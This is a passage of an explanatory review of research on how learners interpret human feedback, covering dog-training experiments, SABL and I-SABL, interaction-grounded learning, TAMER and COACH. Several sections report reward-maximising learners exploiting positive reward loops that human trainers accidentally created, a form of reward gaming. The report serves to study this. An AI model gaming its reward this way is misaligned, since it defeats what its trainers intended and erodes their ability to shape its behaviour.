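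The scale mixed two kinds of feedback. A shock or a biscuit is a standard reinforcement, while scolding and praise are forms of communication. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and another 40 used one with only verbal feedback, from harsh scolding to strong praise. The labels made no detectable difference. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created a loop that gave the dog a net positive reward, so people seem to give biscuits in much the same way as they give praise.

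Individual people gave feedback in different ways. A clustering analysis found 15 people who rewarded correct actions and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted path tile, even one that took the dog away from the house. Only five of them failed to mention the house when describing the goal beforehand, so most had understood the task. The remaining eight people fell into small groups. The 2015 report used a different measure of similarity and got groups of 17, 17 and 5, so the exact sizes don't mean much, but both analyses found the same two main patterns.

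Rewarding places makes loops even easier, because the dog can pace up and down the path. It would also confuse a sign-reading learner that took the feedback literally, because moving forwards and moving back on the same tile would both count as correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to understand the difference between path and garden. Either way, they were trying to tell the dog something other than what the formula assumes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis than for this particular version of communication. In the 2015 analysis, Ho and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximising dog.

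### Rewards for a dog that improves

The trainers in Experiment 1 could not see a dog go round a loop, because each dog took one step and disappeared. Trainers might also reward early steps generously at first and less later, which would remove the loop before it mattered.

Experiment 2a tested this with one dog over eight days. The dog made the same moves for every participant, regardless of feedback. It wandered at random for two days, improved over the next three, and behaved perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop. The 37 participants with usable data gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of them gave it a net reward. Their rewards for the three steps before the last one had fallen a little each day, but still averaged about 0.65 on day 8, more than a praise.

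In Experiment 2b, 41 people trained the dog for longer, with seven perfect days before it walked the loop on day 12. By then the dog earned only +0.19 on average for the loop, which was not significantly different from zero. Rewards for the early steps had dropped to about 0.43.

The case against reinforcement is weakest here, because people who saw a dog succeed for long enough did cut their rewards until this loop no longer gave a net reward. Ho and colleagues reply that anyone trying to remove the loop could have made its net reward clearly negative, and that other loops may have remained. That is fair, but the simple communication model doesn't explain the decline either, because a correct action is as correct on day 12 as on day 2. One explanation is that feedback also depends on the learner's current skill, so people praise a beginner for things they expect from an expert.

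The participants in Experiment 2a were also convinced that they were teaching the dog. On a five-point scale starting at "not responsive at all", they rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 on average, and all 37 rated their own skill as trainers above the middle of the scale. They tracked the dog's ability from day to day very accurately but didn't notice that their feedback had no effect on it.

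### Dogs that learn from the feedback

In Experiment 3a, the dogs did respond to feedback. Each of the 180 participants was assigned one of six kinds of learner and trained it for ten days of up to ten steps each. They gave feedback with five buttons instead of a slider. This probably lost little information, because 79% of the responses in Experiment 1a were already within 0.05 of a marked point on the slider.

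Four of the learners maximised reward. Two were *model-free*, meaning they learned the value of each action by trial and error, much as habits form. The other two were *model-based*, meaning they used the layout of the grid to plan the most rewarding route. Each type came in a neutral version, which assumed that untried actions were worth nothing, and an optimistic version, which assumed they were worth a lot and so tried more of them.

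The other two learners treated feedback as evidence of which policy the trainer wanted. One began with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely (2³ × 3⁴ × 4, since the three corners other than the house offer two moves each, the four edge tiles offer three and the centre offers four). The second considered only the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral. All six dogs followed what they had learned 80% of the time and otherwise tried something else at random.

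Before involving people, the researchers used simulated trainers to check that the task was possible. One punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards, and gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path. This taught all six learners. Another also rewarded each correct step, and it worked mainly for the sign-readers. A human trainer could therefore have taught any of the dogs with the right feedback.

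People taught all six dogs to stay on the path. They could also teach the sign-readers to go into the house, but the reward-maximising dogs generally stayed outside collecting rewards. The better a dog was at maximising reward, the less success people had teaching it. Planners did worse than trial-and-error learners, and optimistic dogs did worse than neutral ones. The dogs that did somewhat better had often settled for a modest reward without discovering the loop that would have earned them more.

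The trainers did not adapt. They gave the reward-maximising dogs about as much for the early steps as they gave the sign-readers, and they gave the planners slightly more than the trial-and-error learners, even though the planners were the best at exploiting them.

Random moves might have hidden what the dogs were doing, so Experiment 3b repeated the study with 180 new people and no random moves. The sign-readers again did much better, and the trainers again failed to cut the rewards that the other dogs were exploiting. If anything, they gave those dogs larger rewards for steps close to the house. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy with muddy shoes, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without crossing a white carpet. The feedback ranged from harsh scolding to high praise. The overall pattern was the same with another 180 people, and there was no detectable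 difference in how they rewarded the different learners.

This is good evidence that people don't naturally design rewards for a learner that will exploit them, but it comes from one small grid, which the researchers designed so that sensible rewards and punishments would create a loop. The participants were online workers who had at most 100 steps to notice the problem. An experienced animal trainer might do better. The researchers asked some participants about dog-training experience, but report no comparison between those with and without it.

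The reward-maximising dogs were also unusual in caring only about feedback. A loop that gives a total reward of 1.20 over six steps averages 0.20 a step, so a dog would have no reason to walk it if the effort of each step even slightly outweighed that reward. Ho and colleagues point out that real dogs and children learn from people, and suggest that both probably interpret feedback as communication. But tiredness or impatience could also keep them out of such loops, and the experiments didn't test real dogs or children.

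The two hypotheses can both be true. A biscuit is a good sign for "correct" partly because dogs like biscuits, and few people would use a shock to mean "correct". The learner in the "blick" and "dax" example had no such clue to what the words meant.

### Why a sign can teach more than a prize

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that reading feedback as information is also the better way to learn from a teacher. In their version, the information is about an action's *value*, so a reward indicates that the action leads somewhere good, even if the learner can't yet see where. They illustrate the alternative with a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. If the pigeon only wants food, stepping away from the button becomes valuable too, because the pigeon can then earn more food by stepping back towards it. The trainer has to punish stepping away,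 and longer tasks need more of these punishments.

Another difficulty comes when the feedback stops. A girl who shares her toys only for her father's praise has no reason to share when he leaves the room, but if she took the praise to mean that sharing was worthwhile, she can carry on. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had been offered it without a reward. A learner that only maximised rewards should have stopped eating it when the rewards ended.

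A learner can also use a sign to infer something about actions it hasn't tried. When a mother scolds a toddler for climbing on a chair, he may work out that she also doesn't want him climbing on the kitchen counter or playing with the shiny knife on top of it. To do this, he has to guess what she has in mind. Ho and colleagues think this need to guess explains why animals rarely train one another with rewards and punishments, although they learn readily from rewards they find themselves. The closest case they found is a female cowbird that responds to a male's song with a mating gesture of her wing, after which he sings that song more often.

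When machines treat human feedback as ordinary reward, people have created loops in which the machine can keep earning reward by returning to an earlier position. People have also stopped giving feedback once the machine has learned a behaviour, and it then starts to unlearn it. A program can avoid the loops by ignoring future rewards, but then it can't plan ahead to earn them. The problems come from pairing this kind of learner with a human trainer. A computer program acting as the trainer can calculate rewards that leave no net gain from returning to an earlier position, but people can't easily do this in their heads.

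### Punishment as a message

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, ran four later experiments on how punishment is received. They found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates its message, and in some situations prefer it. People also expected a punishment to teach more when the intention behind it was easier to work out. These findings are mostly about what people expect to work, and they fit well with the dog trainers, who used shocks and scoldings in the same way.

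The learner has to trust the trainer to learn from the feedback. The sign-reading formula builds in this trust by assuming that the trainer rewards correct actions and punishes wrong ones. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) dropped that assumption in *What people learn from punishment*. They told 358 people about imaginary societies in which an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punished them harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants rated how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority, before and after learning of its response.

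When participants believed the authority cared about justice, a punishment made the act seem considerably more wrong, and a harsh one more so than a mild one. When they believed it didn't particularly care, they learned much less about the act. When they already knew the act was harmless, they concluded that the authority was biased against the person it had punished. A Bayesian model reproduced these judgements by estimating the act's wrongness and the authority's motives together. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe applies this to a toddler sent to time-out for biting a sibling. If biting seemed reasonable to him during a squabble, he may learn only that his parent is unfair.

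The form of a punishment also matters. Mott and Solomon distinguished punishments that aim to hurt the wrongdoer from those that aim to undo the harm they caused, and found that people see the second kind as a sign that the wrongdoer will change for the better.

But people don't punish only to communicate. If they did, giving them another way to communicate should make punishment unnecessary. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* tested something close to this in a Prisoner's Dilemma game, where each player can cooperate or exploit the other's cooperation. Players who could tell an exploitative partner how they felt punished them less often, but still punished a good deal.

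## Learners that must work out what silence or an unfamiliar signal means

The sign-reading dogs in the garden took a reward to mean "correct" and a punishment to mean "wrong", but they learned nothing when the trainer gave neither. Trainers often stay silent on purpose. In clicker training, for example, withholding the click is usually the only way the trainer signals "wrong". In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built a virtual dog that can also learn from silence.

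A simulated dog stands in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of 12 points around the edge, three on each side, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. The trainer wants it to run towards the rat. She can press one key for reward, another for punishment, or neither. The program treats the three points on each side as unrelated, so the dog has to learn a direction for each point separately. With four directions for each of the 12 points, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible policies.

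### Four training strategies

The trainers were mostly university students and amateur dog trainers. Loftin and colleagues sorted their sessions by how often the trainer responded to correct and to wrong moves:

| Strategy | After a correct move | After a wrong move | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually responds | usually responds | 93 |
| Reward-focused | usually responds | usually silent | 125 |
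| Punishment-focused | usually silent | usually responds | 6 |
| Inactive | usually silent | usually silent | 3 |

"Usually" means more than half the time. The 2014 paper reports the counts as numbers of people, but *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports them as numbers of training sessions, and one person could complete several.

The reward-focused group is large partly because many of the trainers came from online dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is common practice. When Loftin and colleagues hired people through Amazon's marketplace instead, 85% of sessions with the dog were balanced and 14% were reward-focused. Showing a robot in place of the dog made no significant difference. Silence therefore has no single correct meaning, and a learner that assumes one will misinterpret some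 people's feedback.

### How SABL reads silence

The dog's learning method is called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, or SABL. It assumes that the trainer first judges whether the move was correct, and gets this wrong with probability *ε*. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability *μ*⁺ and otherwise rewards the dog. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability *μ*⁻ and otherwise punishes it. This gives a probability for each response:

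| Response | If the move was correct | If the move was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − *ε*)(1 − *μ*⁺) | *ε*(1 − *μ*⁺) |
| Punishment | *ε*(1 − *μ*⁻) | (1 − *ε*)(1 − *μ*⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − *ε*)*μ*⁺ + *εμ*⁻ | *εμ*⁺ + (1 − *ε*)*μ*⁻ |

For each rat position, SABL stores the probability that each direction is correct. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move, and the next time a rat appears in that position, the dog runs in the most probable direction.

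Suppose a rat appears at the top, the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. All four directions started at 25%. The trainer is reward-focused, with *μ*⁺ = 0.1, *μ*⁻ = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.05, the values that Loftin and colleagues used in a simulation. The probability of silence is

- if left is correct: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14
- if left is wrong: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

and the new probability that left is correct is

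0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 0.05.

The other three directions rise to 32% each. An explicit punishment would have lowered left to 2%, so this trainer's silence is nearly as strong evidence against left as a "no" would be.

The same silence from a punishment-focused trainer (*μ*⁺ = 0.9, *μ*⁻ = 0.1) would raise the probability of left to 67%. Silence from a balanced trainer, with both rates at 0.1, would keep it at 25%, because silence is then equally likely after correct and wrong moves. The update after a reward or punishment doesn't depend on the trainer's strategy. In the table, 1 − *μ*⁺ appears in both entries for a reward and cancels out, as does 1 − *μ*⁻ for a punishment.

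### Inferring the strategy

Someone must set SABL's two silence rates before training, when a new trainer's habits are still unknown. An extended version, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates these rates during training, using rat positions where rewards and punishments have already shown which direction is correct.

Say the dog is almost certain that it should run up for the rat at the top. It has also run right for that rat twice, and the trainer was silent both times. Silence after a wrong move has probability 0.86 for the reward-focused trainer above, 0.14 for the punishment-focused one and 0.10 for the balanced one. If the three were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is reward-focused is now

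0.86² / (0.86² + 0.14² + 0.10²) = 0.96.

From then on, the dog can treat her silence about other rats as a "no".

With 12 rat positions there are too many policies to check one by one, and the silence rates can take any value from 0 to 1. I-SABL therefore uses *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between two estimates. It starts with a random policy and works out how well each pair of silence rates would explain the feedback so far if that policy were the target. It then gives every direction, at every rat position, the score

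*α* × (rewards − punishments) + *β* × silences.

The weight *α* is positive if the trainer is right more than half the time. The weight *β* is negative if her silences seem to follow wrong moves and positive if they seem to follow correct ones. The program forms a new policy from the highest-scoring directions and repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing.

### Results with human trainers

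Loftin and colleagues first compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as a number, +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, and chose the direction with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other counted it as 0. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0.

SABL's advantage can't come from interpreting silence, because it ran with both silence rates at 0.1 and so ignored silence too. The advantage may come from using only the last key press after each move, which let trainers correct a slip, while the numeric learners added up every press. Slips were common enough to matter, since about 8.5% of explicit answers across the two studies were wrong, and one participant complained of hitting the wrong buttons at first.

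The second study is a better test of silence because it compared I-SABL with SABL. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Most of these trainers had experience with dogs, and three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, so there was plenty of silence to learn from. The two methods took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the directions right. I-SABL did better only after that, as expected, because it has to learn some directions from explicit answers before it can interpret silence.

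Only 26 people finished a session in that study, and they chose when to stop, so the percentages also depend on their patience. I-SABL would have offered much less benefit with people like the Amazon workers, who rarely stayed silent.

### When "yes" is unfamiliar too

The virtual dog knows from the start what the reward key means. In interaction-grounded learning, the setting of the "blick" and "dax" example, the learner doesn't know what any signal means, whether a gesture, a click or a typed reply. It has to find both a good policy and a *decoder*, a rule that turns signals into rewards of 1 or 0.

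It can't simply look for the policy and decoder that together produce the most decoded reward, because a decoder that reads every signal as 1 would win at once. In their 2021 paper, Xie and colleagues instead compare the policy with one known to be bad, such as acting at random, and maximise the difference in decoded reward. If the signal depends only on the true reward, they show that this difference equals

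(*V* − *V*_random) × (*D*₁ − *D*₀).

*V* is the policy's average true reward, and *V*_random is the average true reward from acting at random. *D*₁ and *D*₀ are the decoder's average outputs when the true reward is 1 and 0, respectively.

Suppose there are ten actions and one of them is right in each situation, so that random actions earn 0.1. A perfect policy with a correct decoder scores

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0) = 0.9.

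A policy that is always wrong, paired with a decoder that swaps "yes" and "no", scores

(0 − 0.1) × (0 − 1) = 0.1.

The swapped solution gets a positive score because both brackets are negative. As with the chairs, the learner can rule it out only because most actions are wrong. With just two actions, the two solutions would tie at 0.5.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The learner named the digit in a picture, then received a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told it what these replies meant. After 60,000 examples it named 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner given the actual rewards and 90.6% for one given the correct labels. Having to work out what the replies meant lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between runs.

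Xie and colleagues show that a learner can't always sort the replies into two groups first and work out later which group means "yes", though that would have worked in this test. For example, a right answer might always produce a picture of a 7, and a wrong answer any of the other nine digits with equal probability. A learner that guesses at random and is right a tenth of the time would then see every digit equally often, just as it would if 3 were the "yes" digit. It can find out which digit means "yes" only by checking which replies follow which actions.

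### Users who signal in different ways

The formula works only if the signal depends on the reward and nothing else. For a smart speaker, that would mean that every user shows annoyance in the same way, whatever they asked for and whatever the speaker did. Later versions relax this condition in different directions:

| Version | Apart from the reward, the signal may depend on | It may not depend on |
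|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | nothing | the situation or the action |
| Action-inclusive (2022) | the action | the situation |
| Personalised (2022) | the situation, including who the user is | the action |

The action-inclusive version suits feedback from brain scans. If a person thinks of a number and a computer displays its guess, the scan reflects both the number on the screen and the person's judgement of whether it matches. Xie and colleagues therefore learn a separate decoder for each action. To determine which decoder output means "good" and which means "bad", they need a baseline policy for each action that is known in advance to be clearly bad, or clearly good, when it takes that action.

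Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) present the personalised version in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*. It is aimed at websites that recommend things to read or watch, where a click is a poor substitute for "yes". They cite a study in which people reading news online clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Their method allows the same reaction to mean different things from different users, as long as each user reacts in the same way to everything they like.

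The learner can't compare one user's signals with another's, so it acts at random for a while and then tries to guess, from the user and the signal, which action it had taken. Suppose it chooses among five answers to a question, and only one is good. Before the signal, each answer has a probability of 20%. If the signal means "yes", the learner must have given the good answer, so that answer's probability rises to 100%. If the signal means "no", it could have given any of the other four, so each of those has a probability of 25%. Maghakian and colleagues count a signal as a reward when it more than doubles the probability of the action taken, here to above 40%, so only the "yes" counts.

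An experiment tested this approach on 100 simulated users who replied with 100 different words. Half the words meant "good" and half meant "bad", but the meanings were reversed for half of the users. The learner correctly sorted the words into two groups and the users into two groups.

This version had no mathematical guarantee. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* and changed the test for a reward. With a sharp cut-off, a tiny error in the estimated probability can turn a 0 into a 1, so they replaced it with a ramp that rises gradually from 0 to 1. When the learner knows the true probabilities, the ramp never overestimates an action's reward and is exact for the best action, so the best policy still scores highest.

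They also made the digit test harder. A right answer now produced a picture of the next digit up, and a wrong answer produced the next digit down. A picture of a 5 therefore meant "yes" if the original digit was 4 and "no" if it was 6. The learner still reached 90.3% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 89.4% with the sharp cut-off, but the difference is too small to mean much over four runs. In another experiment, the learner chose among five answers and received typed replies from a language model simulating users. The model was instructed to sound satisfied or dissatisfied, so every reply expressed a clear opinion, which real users' replies may not.

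### Guarantees for longer interactions

The guarantees limit *regret*, the total reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. For both the original and the personalised methods, regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3). The limit on average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/*T*^(1/3), so halving that limit takes about 8 times as many rounds.

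All these methods assume that each interaction is a single step. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the personalised version to tasks with several steps and one signal at the end, such as a conversation in which a program asks a question before making a booking. Its bound on the total loss over *T* rounds is about *T*^(3/4), so halving the average loss can take 16 times as many rounds. The method needs the extra rounds to learn how to reach each possible final situation often enough to collect signals there. Zhang, Luo and colleagues don't know whether a better method could avoid this.

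In a simulated test, the signal had its usual meaning in 70% of episodes and the opposite meaning in 30%. The learner could see which type of episode it was in, but nobody told it that the meaning changed. Over 40,000 episodes, its average reward approached 0.70, compared with 0.729 for the best possible policy. On restaurant and movie bookings adapted from existing dialogues, it reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong options in that test, so they may have been easier to reject than real mistakes.

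The 2026 paper also lists a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues that learns from feedback in ordinary language. The method's guarantee depends on a reliable way to verify the signal, so it avoids part of the problem of working out what the signal means.

### Wrong assumptions about the trainer

Loftin and colleagues measured what a wrong assumption costs by having simulated trainers teach a learner to reach a goal on a 15 × 15 grid. With 48 possible goals and four rules about which obstacles to avoid, there were 192 possible target behaviours. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner's best guess was the right one:

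| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL, inferring the strategy | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | usually failed | 51 |

A learner that wrongly assumes a balanced trainer ignores silence, so it learns slowly but suffers no lasting harm. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's real strategy is much worse. The learner then counts every silent "no" as a "yes", like the silence that raised "left" from 25% to 67%, and becomes more confident in its mistakes.

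I-SABL does nearly as well as a learner that knows the strategy, and under the punishment-focused trainer it needed only 15 explicit answers in its 76 steps. But these trainers behaved exactly as the formula assumes, with a fixed strategy and the right error rate, and people don't always do that. In the first study with human trainers, the trainer changed strategy between the first half and the second in about 15% of sessions, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant rewarded successes at first and began to punish mistakes once the dog had "learned". Silence from that person meant "no" early on and something closer to "yes" later. I-SABL cannot represent such a change. Explicit answers are safer to interpret, but I-SABL must still assume that the trainer is right more than half the time, since otherwise the meanings of "yes" and "no" would swap.

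Interaction-grounded learning has no explicit feedback, so it depends even more on the designer's assumptions. If three of the five answers in the earlier example are good, a "yes" leaves three possibilities at 33% each, and a "no" leaves two at 50% each. With the cut-off at 40%, the learner counts the "no" as a reward and learns to give bad answers, and it can't detect the mistake from the signals.

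Maghakian and colleagues saw something like this with real data. When their learner allowed for only two levels of satisfaction, it sometimes tried to get reactions that were obviously negative. They think this happened because people ignore most of what a website shows them, which makes strong dislike as rare as strong approval, so the learner couldn't use rarity to tell the two apart. They added a third level for indifference and gave the learner a partial list of signals that definitely meant dislike. The learner no longer had to work out the meaning of every signal by itself, but someone had to know beforehand what some of the signals meant.

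A wrong assumption about what the signal depends on can be just as damaging. Xie and colleagues describe a case with ten numbered situations, in each of which the right action has the same number as the situation. The signal is the action's number, plus one if the action was right. A learner that always acts correctly receives all ten numbers equally often, and so does one that acts at random. The original method compares only how often each signal appears under the two, so it gives perfect behaviour a score of 0. Always choosing action 1, with a decoder that reads the signal "1" as "yes", scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right only a tenth of the time.

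For tasks with several steps, Zhang and colleagues also require the designer to supply the value of any point where every possible action earns the same reward. A conversation can reach such a point if, for instance, the program gets stuck and can only say "I don't know". The signals there don't vary with the action, so the learner can't use them to tell whether this is a good or bad place to end up. Zhang and colleagues suggest a value of 0 for a useless reply.

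## Robots trained by button presses: TAMER and COACH

SABL and I-SABL assume that a correct move stays correct throughout training. TAMER and COACH, two methods for training robots with button presses, differ on whether feedback for the same action should stay the same. TAMER treats each press as a rating of an action, so an action should earn about the same rating whenever the robot takes it. COACH treats a press as a comparison with what the robot usually does, so the same action can earn praise early in training and blame later.

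### How TAMER learns

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a trainer who watches a program act on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict her key presses. At each time step it does four things:

1. It adds up the presses since the last step.
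2. If the total isn't zero, it moves its prediction for the action she was judging part of the way towards that total.
3. It predicts the feedback for every action it could take now.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

The second step follows the rule

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (feedback − old prediction).

With a step size of 0.2, a first "yes" (counted as 1) raises a prediction from 0 to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. The program calculates its predictions from features of the situation, so one press also changes the predictions for similar situations. The program doesn't change its predictions when the trainer presses no button, because she may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

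The program never tries actions at random. If it does something bad, the trainer disapproves until the program's prediction for that action falls below its prediction for another, which it then tries. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are good. If she hasn't thought of the best action, the program may never try it.

In the falling-blocks game Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so people could judge every placement. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. There the program acted every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than anyone can respond. TAMER therefore divides each press among recent actions, according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. Knox and Stone assumed that her delay was equally likely to be anything from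 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which gives these shares:

| Time before the press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 37.5% |

Human feedback gave TAMER programs a fast start, but not the best final performance. Nine people trained Tetris programs, and after two practice runs their programs were clearing about 66 lines a game by the third game. The closest comparable method had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they took thousands of games and had learned nothing after 500. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER did better than a standard reinforcement learning program for the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of that program caught up. The trainer's own skill isn't the limit, since Zhang and colleagues report that a 2018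 version of TAMER, which learned from the pixels of a video game, ended up playing better than the people who had trained it.

### Why TAMER doesn't look ahead

TAMER chooses the action it predicts will get the most favorable next press and ignores all later presses. The trainer has already looked ahead, so the program doesn't have to work out the later benefit itself. If she approves when the car rolls away from the goal, she does so because she knows the car needs a run-up.

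Adding up future approval would also do harm, because people mostly approve. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had programs that couldn't clear even ten lines a game, yet all eight gave more reward than punishment.

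A program that looks ahead is therefore likely to find positive reward cycles, like the dog's loop through the garden. To test this, Knox and Stone used the predictions learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers as rewards for a program that looked ahead. With a discount rate of 0.99, 18 of the 19 sets of predictions led to the worst possible performance, and with a rate of 1 all 19 did. But those people had been training a program that didn't look ahead, and they might have given different feedback to one that did. So in a second experiment, 42 online workers trained a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, and each robot used one of five discount rates during the training. The robots again did worse the further they looked ahead. Some trainers tried to adapt, and with rates of 0.99 and 1 most of them gave more punishment than reward, but this was often not enough.

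Looking ahead can work if reaching the goal doesn't end the rewards. When Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start each time it arrived and let it keep collecting rewards, robots with discount rates up to 0.99 generally learned the task. The far-sighted ones also seemed to learn where the goal was, not just the steps leading to it, which would help if something blocked the usual path. With TAMER, the trainer has to approve the steps of a new route herself. But this maze was so small that the program could recalculate its whole plan about 40 times per step. When it mostly updated its plans for nearby squares, as programs must in larger tasks, performance dropped again.

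### The same step praised and punished

TAMER's predictions make sense only if the trainer's standards stay the same. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that people expect more as a program improves. The garden experiments also suggested this, because people reduced their rewards for a dog that had behaved well for days. But those trainers could simply have been getting tired.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran an experiment that rules out tiredness as an explanation. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told the workers that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.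 The workers watched three walks and set a slider after every step, from −50 for the harshest punishment to 50 for the largest reward.

In the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the long detour, whatever feedback it had received. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that walk:

| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
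| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

All three groups judged the same step after the same amount of work. People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. Those two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so there is no reason to think that people judge a dog that stays mediocre more harshly than one that gets worse.

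MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback *policy-dependent* because it depends on the learner's current policy as well as on the action. It causes problems for any method that gives "good" a fixed meaning. SABL, for example, counts every reward for the detour as evidence that the detour is the target behaviour. If the trainer rewards the detour five times while the dog is still performing badly, she later needs five punishments to cancel those rewards.

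TAMER gives more weight to recent feedback, so its prediction for the detour eventually falls. But it updates a prediction only when it receives feedback on that action or a similar one. It may therefore compare a new prediction for one action, learned when the trainer was strict, with an old prediction for another, learned when the trainer was easy to please.

### Approval as advantage

COACH assumes that the trainer's feedback measures the action's advantage, which in symbols is

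*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the current policy. *V*(*s*) is the average of these values over all actions, weighted by how often the learner chooses each one.

MacGlashan and colleagues show with three actions how this turns praise into blame. With some made-up numbers, suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. A dog that crosses the green 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time has an average value of

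0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8.

The advantage of the detour is then 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, so the trainer praises it. The next two rows repeat the calculation for a dog that takes the detour 80% of the time and for one that takes the shortest route 90% of the time:

| The dog usually takes | Average value | Advantage of the green | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
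| the green (90%) | 0.8 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| the detour (80%) | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| the shortest route (90%) | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

The detour's value stays at 6, but its advantage falls from 5.2 to −3.3. Praise for the shortest route also fades as the dog adopts it, and would reach zero if the dog always took it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers learn to give feedback in much the same way when they shape behaviour.

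### The COACH update

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, the person giving feedback replaces the critic.

Its update comes from a standard formula for how a policy's performance changes when the program adjusts the numbers *θ* that determine it:

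change in performance = Σₛ *d*(*s*) Σₐ ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *d*(*s*) is how often the learner is in situation *s*, *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that it chooses action *a* there, and ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) is how that probability responds to a small change in each number. Three steps lead from this to a rule that a robot can use:

- The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so when some rise, others must fall by the same total. The ∇*π* terms for one situation therefore add up to zero, and subtracting *V*(*s*) from every *Q*(*s*, *a*) leaves the sum unchanged. This replaces *Q* with the advantage *A*.
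- The robot can't try every action at once. It tries one at a time, and tries likely actions more often. Dividing by *π*(*s*, *a*) corrects for this.
- The robot doesn't know *A*, so the trainer's feedback *f* takes its place.

The result is

change in *θ* = learning rate × *f* × ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) / *π*(*s*, *a*).

For a program that stores one preference per action and uses softmax, this rule is the same as the one in the earlier four-action example, except that *f* replaces "reward − baseline". The program doesn't subtract a baseline because the trainer has already done so in her head. If she gives no feedback, *f* is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

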